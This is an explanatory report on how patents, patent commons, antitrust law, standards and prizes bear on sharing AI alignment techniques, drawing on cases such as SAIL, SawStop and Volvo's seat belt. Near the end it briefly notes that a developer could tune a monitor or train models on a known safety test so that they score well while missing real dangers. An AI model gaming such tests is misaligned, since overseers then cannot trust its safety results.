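The Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), which Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others launched in April 2026, is the closest thing the AI industry has to a patent pool. Its members may use, without paying royalties, one another's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude. The licence probably covers most ways of training a model to be safer, but it gives no access to secret methods. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which both have relevant patent applications, did not join at launch. Competition law usually allows rivals to share patents like this, but it is much stricter when they agree to hold back a safety technology, as the US government accused carmakers of doing in 1969.

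### Who joined, and on what terms

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) announced that its founders are Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Genentech, a biotechnology company owned by Roche. The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma also joined, and eBay and TD Bank became board observers. Jamster Capital runs the foundation day to day. Jamster's founder, John Amster, also co-founded RPX, which buys patents so that nobody can use them to sue its clients.

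According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and members cannot transfer it or pass on their rights. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. Scherer points out that companies typically spend millions resolving patent disputes, so for a large developer the fee is a small price for protection against them.

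The founders say they want to spend money on research instead of lawsuits. They also expect some AI patents to end up with companies that make no products and earn their money by suing. SAIL can stop its members from suing one another over foundation models, but it can't do much about those companies. They don't need a licence because they make no products, so they have no reason to join.

### Would the licence cover a training method, a monitor or a safety test?

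According to Scherer, the licence covers foundation models and the software that enables them, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model for a particular field. Whether it covers an alignment technique may therefore depend more on where a company uses the technique than on how it works.

| Technique | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
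|---|---|---|
| Training method | Training a general-purpose model with human feedback or a written constitution | Training a model specifically to give medical advice |
| Monitor | A check inside the software that runs the model | A separate product that a bank uses to supervise its AI agents |
| Safety test | A test that a developer runs on a general-purpose model during training | A test of one hospital's chatbot |

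Training methods are the clearest case. Monitors are harder to classify, because the same code could run in the model's own software or in an application that uses the model. A patent owner could argue that a safety test only measures a model and doesn't enable it. The table is a judgement based on the general categories, and in a real dispute the definition of covered technologies in SAIL's membership agreement would matter more.

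An independent testing company or university that has not joined probably gets no rights under the licence, even when it tests a member's model, because the member cannot pass on its rights. The full fee is about equal to Manifund's average grant in 2025, so a small safety group would need the discount.

The licence also does not distinguish techniques that make models safer from those that make them more capable. SAIL's stated purpose is to speed up the development of foundation models, so any benefit to safety is a by-product.

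### Whose patents, and how many?

Scherer cites LexisNexis data suggesting that IBM owns about 60 per cent of the patents likely to qualify, Microsoft 32 per cent and Anthropic 0.3 per cent. Meta presumably owns most of the rest, because Block, Figma and Genentech have not been active in patenting this kind of technology.

About 41 per cent of Anthropic's patents would probably qualify, compared with 4.3 per cent of IBM's, 3 per cent of Microsoft's and 1.7 per cent of Meta's. Anthropic is therefore sharing a large part of a very small collection, and in return it can use the patents of two of the industry's biggest patent owners. IBM's gain is less obvious, apart from protection from lawsuits by members that join later.

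Reports of the launch differ on how many patents the members are sharing. Scherer writes that the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* also gives 33,000 but doesn't limit them to AI, while Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* gives more than 20,000.

According to the launch announcement, the 33,000 figure counts patent families, not single patents, and includes every family that members have filed or acquired since 2019, on any subject. Members license only the families on foundation models. If those make up 3 to 4.3 per cent of the total, as they do at Microsoft and IBM, members license roughly 1,000 to 1,400 families.

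Lawyers also disagree about whether SAIL is a patent pool. CMS and Marks & Clerk call it one, but Scherer does not, because members pay no royalties. "Patent commons for members" is a better description. Without royalties, members can't use SAIL to keep fees high, as companies that pool rival methods might.

SAIL could still reduce the incentive to invent, as Lampe and Moser found that patent pools did in the 1930s. A member can't use a patent to keep a better training method from other members, but it can keep the method secret, so SAIL might even encourage secrecy. The effect is probably small, because frontier developers already rely much more on secrecy than on patents.

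Many of the patents that matter most for alignment are outside the agreement. American companies that had not joined at launch included OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI, Amazon and Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind. SAIL therefore does not cover DeepMind's patent applications on abstention and two-model generation, or OpenAI's on content moderation. *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026), published on 29 May, described the commons as still seeking members.

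Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several leading companies want to keep their tools proprietary because they are doing well. No Chinese company had joined either, although China accounts for 74 per cent of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL for Jamster, said it had not ruled out Chinese companies but was wary of any with a history of ignoring patents.

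### The Linux model

Biel says SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network, which protects the free operating system Linux. IBM and several other companies set up the network in 2005 because they feared that patent lawsuits would scare businesses away from free software. It now has more than 4,000 members, which own over three million patents (Open Invention Network, 2026). Google, Amazon and Alibaba take part in it, but none of them was in SAIL at launch.

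The network keeps a list of software packages, and each member lets the others use its patents in anything on the list. Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* has several rules that an alignment commons could copy:

- The licence covers patents that a member acquires later, so a member can't keep an important improvement for itself.
- A member that sues another over the listed software loses its licence to the network's own patents.
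- A member can limit its commitment with 30 days' notice, but patents it acquires in the following year still count.
- A member that sells a patent must make the buyer accept the licence.

The last rule helps with companies that exist only to sue. According to Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 Facts at a Glance*, 87 per cent of their patents originally came from other corporations. A commons can't make such companies join, but it can stop members from selling them patents they could use against the other members.

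The network was free for everyone until January 2026, when it introduced annual fees for new coverage. Companies with revenue above $500 million pay $24,000, while those below $10 million still pay nothing, which is cheaper for a startup than SAIL's standard fee. Free membership probably helped the network grow.

It could also help alignment directly. Anyone can nominate open-source software for the list. If a safety group nominated an open-source monitoring tool and the network accepted it, participants in the new agreement would license any of their patents that covered the tool. More than 100 organisations, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had committed to that agreement by its launch. Acceptance is not guaranteed, because the network takes a "conservative, consensus-driven approach" to additions, according to Open Invention Network's *Linux System Definition Branding*.

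SAIL may be harder to expand because frontier developers compete on the foundation models themselves. Companies that use Linux mostly compete on what they build with it, so they lose little by protecting it together. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks SAIL's membership could still "snowball", because each new member makes the licence more valuable to the next.

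### A commons that did not spread its inventions

Sharing many patents in a commons does not necessarily get the inventions used. The best evidence comes from the Eco-Patent Commons, which IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony started in January 2008. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents on 94 environmental inventions, such as ways of treating waste water. Anyone could use them for free if the use helped the environment. The owners could not withdraw their pledges, but they could still enforce the patents against companies that sued them.

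Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*, tested whether free access to pledged inventions encouraged people to build on them. They matched 90 of the pledged inventions with 94 similar unpledged ones by year of first application, type of technology and patent office. They then counted how often later patents cited each group, before and after the pledges. If free access had this effect, citations of the pledged group should have risen relative to the other group.

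Citations to the pledged inventions did not rise. In the study's preferred models, these inventions received about 25 per cent fewer citations than the others, both before and after the pledge. An earlier study by Hall and Helmers was inconclusive because it had little more than three years of data after most of the pledges, compared with about eight in the later study.

The economists also asked inventors who had cited a pledged patent whether free access had influenced them. Only ten answered, and none of them knew that the patent was in the commons, although they all worked for member companies.

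Citations miss anyone who used an invention without patenting something new. But the companies had no better evidence, because nobody tracked use. They had decided not to make users register, in case this put people off. As a result, managers had no success stories to justify the effort, and the commons closed in 2016. By July 2017, about four-fifths of the patents were no longer active, many because their owners had stopped paying renewal fees.

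Interviews with the participating companies suggest why so few people were interested. The website listed patents by company instead of by technology, users had to look them up one at a time, and nobody offered technical help. Some participants thought that the main users would be in developing countries, but the patents covered no low-income countries. People there had always been free to use the inventions but lacked the training.

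The companies also chose which patents to pledge and got little in return beyond good publicity, so they had reason to pick ones they did not need. Xerox pledged a patent on cleaning contaminated soil less than a year and a half before the patent expired.

SAIL should avoid some of these problems. Its members get access to rivals' patents in return for their own, and the licence covers patents on a whole area of technology, not just a few that each member picks. But it doesn't include code, data or advice. An alignment commons would have to add these for its techniques to spread, and should probably record who adopts each technique.

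### When carmakers shared their pollution controls

Companies that agree to share safety technology can still be accused of delaying it. In 1955, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on devices to control air pollution. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring for 16 years to delay the devices, according to Pop History Dig.

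Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* also reported allegations that the carmakers finally acted only because outside companies had developed similar devices, and that they used the patent agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents. The carmakers denied doing anything wrong.

Rivals might want to delay a safety technology if adopting it would leave them all worse off. Suppose the technique in the earlier example costs each of the five companies $15 million to run and saves it $12 million in accidents. A company that adopts it alone also wins $10 million worth of customers from the others, for a net gain of $7 million. But if all five adopt it, none gains customers and each is $3 million worse off. The five would do better by agreeing not to use the technique, but outsiders would then lose protection worth $100 million.

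An agreement on what to pay outsiders can do similar damage. Suppose a startup could develop the technique for 30, but the five companies agreed to pay at most 5 each. The startup would get only 25, so it would not do the research, even though the technique would be worth 60 to the companies before running costs.

The carmakers settled the case, so no trial established whether their agreement had slowed the technology. Later private lawsuits did not establish this either. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay. The carmakers' case is therefore better evidence of how cooperation could go wrong than of how much harm the agreement did.

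The settlement with the Department of Justice banned agreements to delay installing the devices. It also banned agreements that would stop a company from making its own statement to regulators about new standards. The second ban is relevant to AI because regulators depend on developers to tell them what is technically possible. If every developer gives the same answer, a regulator may never learn that one of them could do better.

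The settlement also restricted cooperation that might have been useful. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the carmakers could not share confidential information about their emission-control technology. The Justice Department later agreed to let the restrictions lapse, but in 1981 the court withdrew its approval of the change because the department had not filed the required explanation of how it would affect competition.

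### What can AI companies do together?

Chrysler had warned that the government's charges would inhibit joint work on pollution. Felstead similarly argued in 2025 and 2026 that legal uncertainty deters AI companies from cooperating on safety. This is plausible because in the United States a company that breaks competition law may have to pay private plaintiffs three times their losses, while refusing to cooperate is usually legal. But the effect is hard to measure, and a company that doesn't want to share its methods can use the law as an excuse.

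The risk varies a lot with what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are judgements and assume that the companies are large competitors.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a technique | Low | Little, since each rival decides for itself whether to use it |
| Licensing patents to one another for free | Fairly low | Members might agree to stop developing alternatives |
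| Sharing results of safety tests | Moderate | The results could reveal plans for unreleased products |
| Agreeing on a minimum safety standard | Moderate | The standard could shut out small rivals, or become the most that anyone does |
| Agreeing to delay new models | High | Customers lose the benefit of competition |
| Agreeing on what to pay for outside safety tools | Very high | The companies are fixing a price |

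American courts treat price-fixing as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other cooperation between rivals by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this more lenient approach for joint research. Partners who notify the government of their project can also be sued only for actual losses, instead of triple that amount. A joint project on detecting deceptive models could qualify, but it would not by itself protect an agreement between the same companies about when to release models.

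Companies now have less official guidance on how far rivals may cooperate. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had used since 2000. They were working on new guidance in 2026. In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, though they have to describe the plan and wait for an answer.

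The European Union automatically exempts many technology licences, but only those between two companies. Under its 2014 regulation, competitors qualified if their combined market share was no more than 20 per cent and the licence contained no seriously harmful terms, such as price-fixing. That regulation expired on 30 April 2026, and the European Commission's September 2025 draft replacement kept the same limit. Frontier developers could easily exceed it. An agreement with as many members as SAIL would need its own assessment whatever their market share.

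A more recent case shows how the Commission separates useful cooperation from the harmful kind. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The three companies had also agreed on a standard opening for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid, which the Commission told them was fine.

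## What happens when a rule or standard requires a patented safety method?

A technical standard, like the tank opening that the German carmakers agreed on, lets different companies' products work together or meet the same level of safety. If following the standard requires a patented invention, the patent's owner can charge far more, because its customers no longer have a choice. Standards bodies usually ask patent owners to promise licenses before adopting a standard. Regulators have less practice at this. In 2025, after a long dispute over one company's patents, American regulators dropped a rule that could have prevented thousands of amputations a year.

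### How a standard makes a patent more powerful

A standard-essential patent is one that anyone following a standard must infringe or license. Suppose a standards body is choosing between two ways of monitoring AI agents. Method A is worth $12 million to each developer that uses it, but one company owns the patent on it. Method B is worth $10 million and is free to use. Either method costs a developer $6 million to build into its product. The product earns $40 million, not counting anything the monitoring adds.

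Before the standards body chooses, a developer would pay at most 2 for method A, because A is worth 2 more than the free method, B. Then the body picks A, and the developer spends 6 to install it. Switching to B would now cost another 6 and provide a method worth 2 less, so the developer would pay up to 8 to keep A. If a law later makes A compulsory, the developer can only pay or withdraw its product. Withdrawing would lose the 40 and the 12, so it would pay up to 52.

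| Stage | Developer's best alternative to paying | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Use the free method | 2 |
| After installing method A | Switch to the free method for another 6 | 8 |
| After a law requires method A | Withdraw the product | 52 |

Economists use the term hold-up for charging more once users are committed to a technology and cannot easily switch. Only 2 of the 52 reflects how good the invention is. The owner and the developer would probably settle on a fee somewhat below the maximum, but the maximum still rises at each stage. A developer that expects this may oppose the standard from the start, so hold-up can also hurt the patent owner.

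An environmental rule has required a patented method before. In the early 1990s, California's air regulators were writing a standard for cleaner petrol. The oil company Unocal gave them its research and said the research was not proprietary, without revealing that the company had applied for a patent. Refiners rebuilt their plants to meet the new standard. Unocal then demanded royalties, and a jury set them at 5.75 cents a gallon. The Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal of deceiving the regulators, and in 2005 the company agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

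### Disclosure, fair terms and free licences

Many standards bodies ask participants to disclose any patents that a draft standard might require. The body can then pick a different method while the draft is still easy to change. Disclosure misses some patents, because applications are confidential at first and companies outside the body have no duty to reveal theirs.

Most bodies also ask the owner to promise to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise rarely includes a price. In the example, developers would say a reasonable fee is close to 2, the most they would have paid before the standard. The owner would point out that its method is worth 12 to the developers. If they cannot agree, a court may have to set the fee.

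Some standards bodies avoid the argument by requiring free licences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, switched from FRAND to royalty-free licensing in 2003. A company that joins one of its working groups agrees to license essential patents for free. It can exclude a patent only by naming it before a deadline, which gives the group a chance to design around it. The policy does not bind companies outside the group.

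Patent owners have the opposite complaint, which they call hold-out, that companies adopt a standard and then put off paying. Suppose a court would only order a developer to pay the 2 it already owed, and there is an even chance that the owner either never sues or loses the case. Refusing to pay then costs the developer 1 on average, plus its lawyers' fees. The threat of an injunction, a court order to stop using the invention, would make delay much riskier, but it also lets an owner demand close to 52.

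The European Union's highest court tried to address both problems in *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015). A patent owner that has promised FRAND terms must warn the user and make a specific offer before it seeks an injunction. The user must then reply promptly and in good faith, with a counter-offer if it rejects the terms.

### Evidence from standards bodies

Patents in standards tend to be valuable. This could be because standards bodies choose good inventions or because inclusion in a standard makes a patent more valuable. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations*, Rysman and Simcoe (2008) tried to separate the two explanations by measuring how often later patents cited those that owners had disclosed to standards bodies.

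In an earlier version, Rysman and Simcoe (2005) compared the disclosed patents with a control group. Later inventors cited the disclosed patents far more often and for much longer. Citations were also linked to the disclosure itself, which suggests that standards bodies add to a patent's importance as well as recognising it. Rysman and Simcoe were cautious about this interpretation. An owner might disclose a patent just as the technology is becoming important anyway. Citations measure technical influence, so they can't show whether owners raised their fees.

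Researchers got a more direct test when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which maintains the Wi-Fi standards, defined a reasonable royalty in March 2015. According to *Bias to Suppress Royalties for Standard Essential Patents*, the new policy said the fee should reflect the value of the smallest product on sale that uses the invention, fit within a reasonable total for all the patents in the standard, and be set without regard to earlier licences that an owner had obtained by threatening an injunction.

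The first of these points matters most for the size of the fee. A 1 per cent royalty on a $500 phone is $5, while 1 per cent on the $5 Wi-Fi chip inside it is 5 cents. The patent owner could in principle ask for a higher percentage of the chip's price, but the 100 per cent needed to collect the same $5 would be hard to defend.

Patent owners objected that the policy would discourage companies from contributing their best technology. In *Study Finds IEEE's 2015 Patent Policy Sowing Uncertainty and Slowing Innovation*, Madigan and Mossoff (2018) summarise research by Kirti Gupta and Georgios Effraimidis that supports this view. Patent Progress, a blog run by a technology trade association, reports that contributions to IEEE standards had been falling before the change and started to rise after it. It also notes that the policy encouraged negotiators to use the new factors but did not require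 them to.

Timothy Simcoe and Qing Zhang studied the IEEE change and the W3C's move to free licences. According to Unified Patents' *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions Shows No Effect*, they found little or no measurable decline in participation after either. If patent owners had depended on royalties from these standards, many should have left the W3C once it required free licences.

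Most of this evidence comes from people with money at stake. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, which earns a great deal from standard-essential patents, while Unified Patents, which challenges patents on behalf of companies, supported Simcoe and Zhang's study. Simcoe and Zhang's result is still more useful for alignment, because it covers two standards bodies and includes a switch to no royalties at all. The IEEE made concessions to patent owners anyway in September 2022, when it announced a replacement policy that changed several of the provisions they disliked, as RPX's *IEEE Updates Hotly Debated Patent Policy* (2022) reports.

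Free licences also seem to suit some industries better than others. *A Tale of Two Layers* (Contreras, 2017) shows that companies file and enforce far fewer patents on internet standards than on other communications standards. Many internet companies earn their money from products and advertising, so a free standard costs them little. Frontier developers are in a similar position, but a startup whose only product is a patented monitoring method might stay away from a standards body that required it to license the method for free.

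### What Volvo gave away

Volvo's three-point seat belt is the standard example of a company sharing a safety patent. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a belt that crosses the chest and hips and fastens with one hand. He applied for a patent in 1958, and Volvo began fitting the belt in 1959.

Accounts of the terms differ slightly. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, the company "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers, but the account doesn't specify whether they had to pay. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* adds that they could use it "without payment or claims". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision to make the design free around 1963, when Volvo started fitting front belts in all its cars worldwide. All three accounts are retrospective, and none quotes a licence or a public pledge. They support the usual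 story that other carmakers paid nothing, but the date and any conditions are uncertain.

The gift mattered because governments soon began to require such belts. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which helped persuade American regulators to require lap and shoulder belts in front seats. American patents then lasted 17 years from grant, and Volvo's was granted in 1962. If Volvo had not given free access, it could have charged its competitors for about a decade after the rule, and they would have had a strong reason to fight the rule.

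The story is weaker as evidence that companies will pay for safety research and then give it away. Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, had developed a diagonal belt in the 1950s because many of its employees were having car accidents. It had asked its vehicle suppliers for belts, but they thought belts would frighten motorists. Vattenfall says Volvo's belt built on its research, so a public body with its own reason to prevent accidents had paid for part of the work.

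Free access didn't make drivers wear the belt either. Volvo's own customers resisted it at first. In August 1984, a quarter of a century after the invention, Germany introduced a fine of 40 marks for not wearing one. The share of people wearing seat belts then rose from about 60 per cent to above 90 per cent, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA).

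### How SawStop's patents complicated a safety rule

SawStop makes table saws that detect when a finger touches the blade and stop the blade within milliseconds, so the user usually gets a small cut instead of losing the finger. The company's founders, who included the patent lawyer Stephen Gass, first tried to license the system to established manufacturers.

Hackaday (2017) reports that a draft agreement with Ryobi in 2002 set the royalty at 3 per cent of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 8 per cent if the whole industry adopted the technology. Ryobi never signed. Ryobi would have known about the increase before committing to anything, and SawStop may have meant the lower rate as a reward for going first, although the increase resembles hold-up. The Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' trade group that opposed the rule, says in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that SawStop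 wanted 8 per cent of the retail price.

The founders then started building saws themselves. In April 2003 they also asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such safety systems on table saws. SawStop's success made it less willing to license its technology. Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, quotes letters that the manufacturer Grizzly gave to the commission. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly that SawStop would earn less from Grizzly's royalties than from selling the same number of its own saws. He said SawStop would offer licences to every manufacturer if the government required the technology. Grizzly asked for a licence again in 2023, and SawStop's chief executive replied that he saw no agreement "in our near future".

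Bosch developed its own system, which stopped injuries without destroying the blade. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission in 2015. A judge found that Bosch's saw infringed two of the four patents in the case, according to the commission's records, and in January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing it. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back to the American market.

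#### A rule that named no technology

The safety commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The proposal set a test that manufacturers could pass by any method, so it did not require SawStop's invention. When a probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one metre per second, the saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe.

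The commission estimated that blade contact caused about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, about 9 per cent of them amputations. It assumed that safety systems would cut the cost of these injuries by 90 per cent, and put the rule's net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Those totals seem to leave out the 90 per cent assumption. Including it would give roughly $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still very large.

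The costs were large too. The price of the cheapest saws would more than double, to $400 or more, and total sales would fall by 17 to 50 per cent. These figures excluded royalties, which the commission could not estimate. The commission also argued that royalties are not a cost to society because they only move money between companies. That is true when a manufacturer pays the royalty, but if the royalty is so high that the manufacturer stops making saws, customers lose a product they wanted and the remaining companies face less competition.

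The commission had no power to license patents or control prices. It hoped that a 36-month delay before the rule took effect would give other companies time to invent alternatives.

The toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker asked for a binding FRAND promise, and for royalties based on the safety mechanism instead of the whole saw. In 2012, SawStop had estimated that its system added about $58 to the cost of a saw. An 8 per cent royalty would be $40 if based on a saw's wholesale price of $500, but less than $5 if based on that $58. The dispute over phones and chips is similar, but the safety mechanism may be the main reason people buy a SawStop saw, which would make the whole saw a more reasonable basis for royalties than a whole phone.

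#### The offer of one patent

By 2016 Gass had more than 100 patents on SawStop's technology. In 2019 SawStop's German parent company told commission staff that it would not work out a licensing scheme until doing so seemed worthwhile. When the commission voted to publish the revised proposal in October 2023, Feldman, one of its members, wrote to both companies to ask whether they would license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms (Feldman 2023).

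Under pressure, SawStop (2024) promised on 28 February 2024 to dedicate one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public when a rule requiring the technology on all table saws took effect. The offer had some value, because opponents of the rule had named this patent as their main obstacle. But it did not cover SawStop's other patents or help manufacturers that wanted to sell safer saws before the rule took effect. SawStop itself thought the rule would probably not take effect for many years.

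At a commission hearing, SawStop's chief executive said he knew of no other patent that would stop competitors from developing this type of technology. In May the company sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer, over three other patents. Felder's system senses an approaching hand and pulls the blade away before contact, and the commission had cited it as proof that alternatives existed. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) said the lawsuit called the company's testimony into question. The companies later settled, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*.

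The commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025. It does not intend to issue a final rule, and any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Under Feldman, by then its acting chairman, the CPSC said the withdrawal prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly" and that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. That misdescribes the rule, which set only a test, but it was more plausible as a prediction about the market, because Felder's saw cost more than $25,000 and Bosch's was no longer on sale in the United States.

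A compulsory standard faced obstacles besides patents. The Power Tool Institute opposed any such standard and preferred the existing voluntary one, which requires blade guards. Many woodworkers objected to the price or wanted to judge the risk for themselves. But SawStop could have removed the monopoly argument by promising to license all its relevant patents on FRAND terms.

Some of the patents have expired, and Altendorf and Felder sell saws with other active safety systems, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports. But waiting for a patent to expire is a poor solution, because the injuries continue in the meantime.

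### Patents in AI standards

The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act, covering areas such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but a company that does is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, while one that uses another method has to prove that it complies. A patent on a method required by a voluntary standard can therefore have some of the power it would have if the standard were compulsory.

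CEN and CENELEC use much the same patent policy as the main international standards bodies. The owner of an essential patent can offer licences for free or on FRAND terms, or refuse both. If the owner refuses, the standard must not depend on the patent. CEN and CENELEC leave the price to the owner and its licensees, and they do not check whether a patent is essential.

The standards were due in April 2025 but have taken much longer. In October 2025 the standards bodies opened the first major draft, on quality management, to public comment and adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A month later, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

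Patents are unlikely to cause much trouble while these standards describe procedures. A requirement to keep logs or let a person stop the system leaves companies free to choose their own software. The risk would grow if a later version specified a particular way of detecting errors or measuring robustness.

The Agentic AI Foundation handles patents through software licences. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Block. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. The protocol has been moving from the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents, to the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a patent grant.

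Under Apache 2.0, each contributor gives every user a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user that sues over patents in the software loses its own licence. Companies that never contributed have granted no licence, so one of them could still claim a patent on part of the protocol. The licence also covers only the contributed work. If a developer patented a monitor that checks each action an agent takes through the protocol, other companies could use the protocol for free but would still need permission to copy the monitor.

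### If a regulator required one developer's method

Rivals could probably work around most of the pending patent applications on alignment techniques, but a rule could prevent this by requiring the patented method. If DeepMind obtained its patent on abstention, for example, and a regulator then required chatbots to compare several of their own answers before responding, competitors could no longer use a different check. Every other chatbot developer would need a license to a patent that previously had only modest value.

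To avoid requiring a patented method, a regulator could require a result, as the table saw proposal did. It could demand that a monitor catch a certain share of dangerous actions and let each developer decide how. Results are harder to test for AI than for saws. A finger-shaped probe behaves the same way every time, but a developer could tune its monitor to do well on the official test and still miss dangers that the test left out. A regulator that doesn't trust its test may prefer to name a method that experts have studied closely. Even with a good test, the patent owner stays in control if only the patented method can pass.

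Before naming a method, a regulator should therefore get a written licensing promise from its owner. SawStop's offer shows what to look for. The promise should cover every patent the owner could use to block compliance, including later ones, and should bind anyone who buys them. It should also start before the rule takes effect, because developers need time to build the method into their systems. A promise that sets a maximum fee, or has an arbitrator set one, would be more useful than one that only says the fee will be "reasonable".

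A patent owner may refuse to promise anything. Under the US Clean Air Act, if a company needs a patent to meet certain emission standards, cannot get a licence on reasonable terms and has no reasonable alternative, the attorney general can ask a court to order a licence on reasonable terms set by the court. The attorney general must first determine that the lack of a licence could substantially reduce competition. The government has seldom, if ever, used this power, but owners may negotiate more readily because it exists. The safety commission had no similar provision for table saws. A law that let a regulator require alignment techniques could include one.

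None of this would help with a trade secret. A developer could tell a regulator that its secret monitoring method works better than any other, but competitors couldn't comply with a rule requiring a method they don't know. The regulator would have to persuade the developer to disclose the method, probably for payment, or choose one that is already public.

A compulsory safety test would raise a further problem if one developer owned it. The owner would know the questions in advance and could train its models to answer them, so its scores would mean less than its rivals' even if it licensed the test for free. It might also learn about rivals' unreleased models by running the test on them. An independent organisation would need to hold the questions and run the test, whoever owned the patent.

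## Could prizes pay for alignment research?

A prize lets a sponsor pay an inventor and make the invention free for everyone, which would have removed the patent argument from the table-saw dispute. This could also work for an alignment technique if judges could tell whether it worked. Judges can now do this for narrow results, such as a new safety test or a way around a safeguard, but not for alignment in general. Past alignment prizes were small and mostly paid for ideas and tests.

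### When a prize beats a patent

In 1983, the economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* explains that Wright's answer depends on what the government and researchers each know. If the government knows as much as researchers do about a project's cost and value, a prize or contract usually works better than a patent. A patent pays for research through higher prices, which act like a heavy tax on the few people who buy the product. The taxes that fund a prize also do some damage, but they are spread more lightly over many more people.

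A patent may be better than a prize if researchers know more than the government. A company has no reason to spend money on an invention it expects nobody to want, because a patent on it would earn nothing, but a badly chosen prize could still pay for it. This argument only partly fits alignment. Developers know more than officials about what a technique would cost, but a patent gives them no reason to consider its value to outsiders.

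Take the technique that costs $30 million to find and is worth $12 million to each of five companies and $100 million to outsiders. Suppose the research has a 50 per cent chance of success. A company that can do it will go ahead if

0.5 × (12 + prize) ≥ 30

so the prize must be at least 48. The sponsor pays only if the research succeeds, so it expects to spend 24. The technique is then free, all five companies adopt it, and society's expected gain is half of 160 minus the cost of 30, or 50.

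A patent could also raise 48, but only if the owner collected the full 12 from each of its four rivals. If the chance of success were 1 in 4, the company would need 108, which is more than any patent could raise. A prize could be set at 108, and the research would still be worth doing because its expected benefit would be 40.

But the sponsor has to choose the size of the prize in advance. If it offers 40 when the company needs 48, nobody does the research. If it offers 100, it overpays by 52. Williams points out that clear examples of either mistake are hard to find, because nobody can observe what a different prize would have achieved.

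### When several teams compete

Now suppose more than one company could do the research, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If several succeed, it is a matter of luck which finishes first and wins the prize.

A second entrant has less to gain than the first. It wins the prize only 37.5 per cent of the time. Because it gets the technique free if its rival succeeds, its own research raises its chance of having the technique only from 50 to 75 per cent, a gain worth 3. It therefore needs a prize of 72 to cover its cost of 30.

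| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each team's chance of winning | Prize needed to attract them all | Expected net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 72 | 60 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29% | 98 | 50 |

Adding the second team raises the net benefit, but adding the third lowers it. If two teams tried the same approach and always succeeded or failed together, the second would add nothing and the net benefit would drop to 20. A sponsor therefore wants teams with different ideas, but a prize alone gives it little control over which ideas they try.

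Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found a similar trade-off in 9,661 contests on the programming platform TopCoder. More competitors meant less effort from each, but a better chance of one outstanding entry. The second effect was larger on the most uncertain problems. Many alignment problems are uncertain in this way, which favours a fairly open contest.

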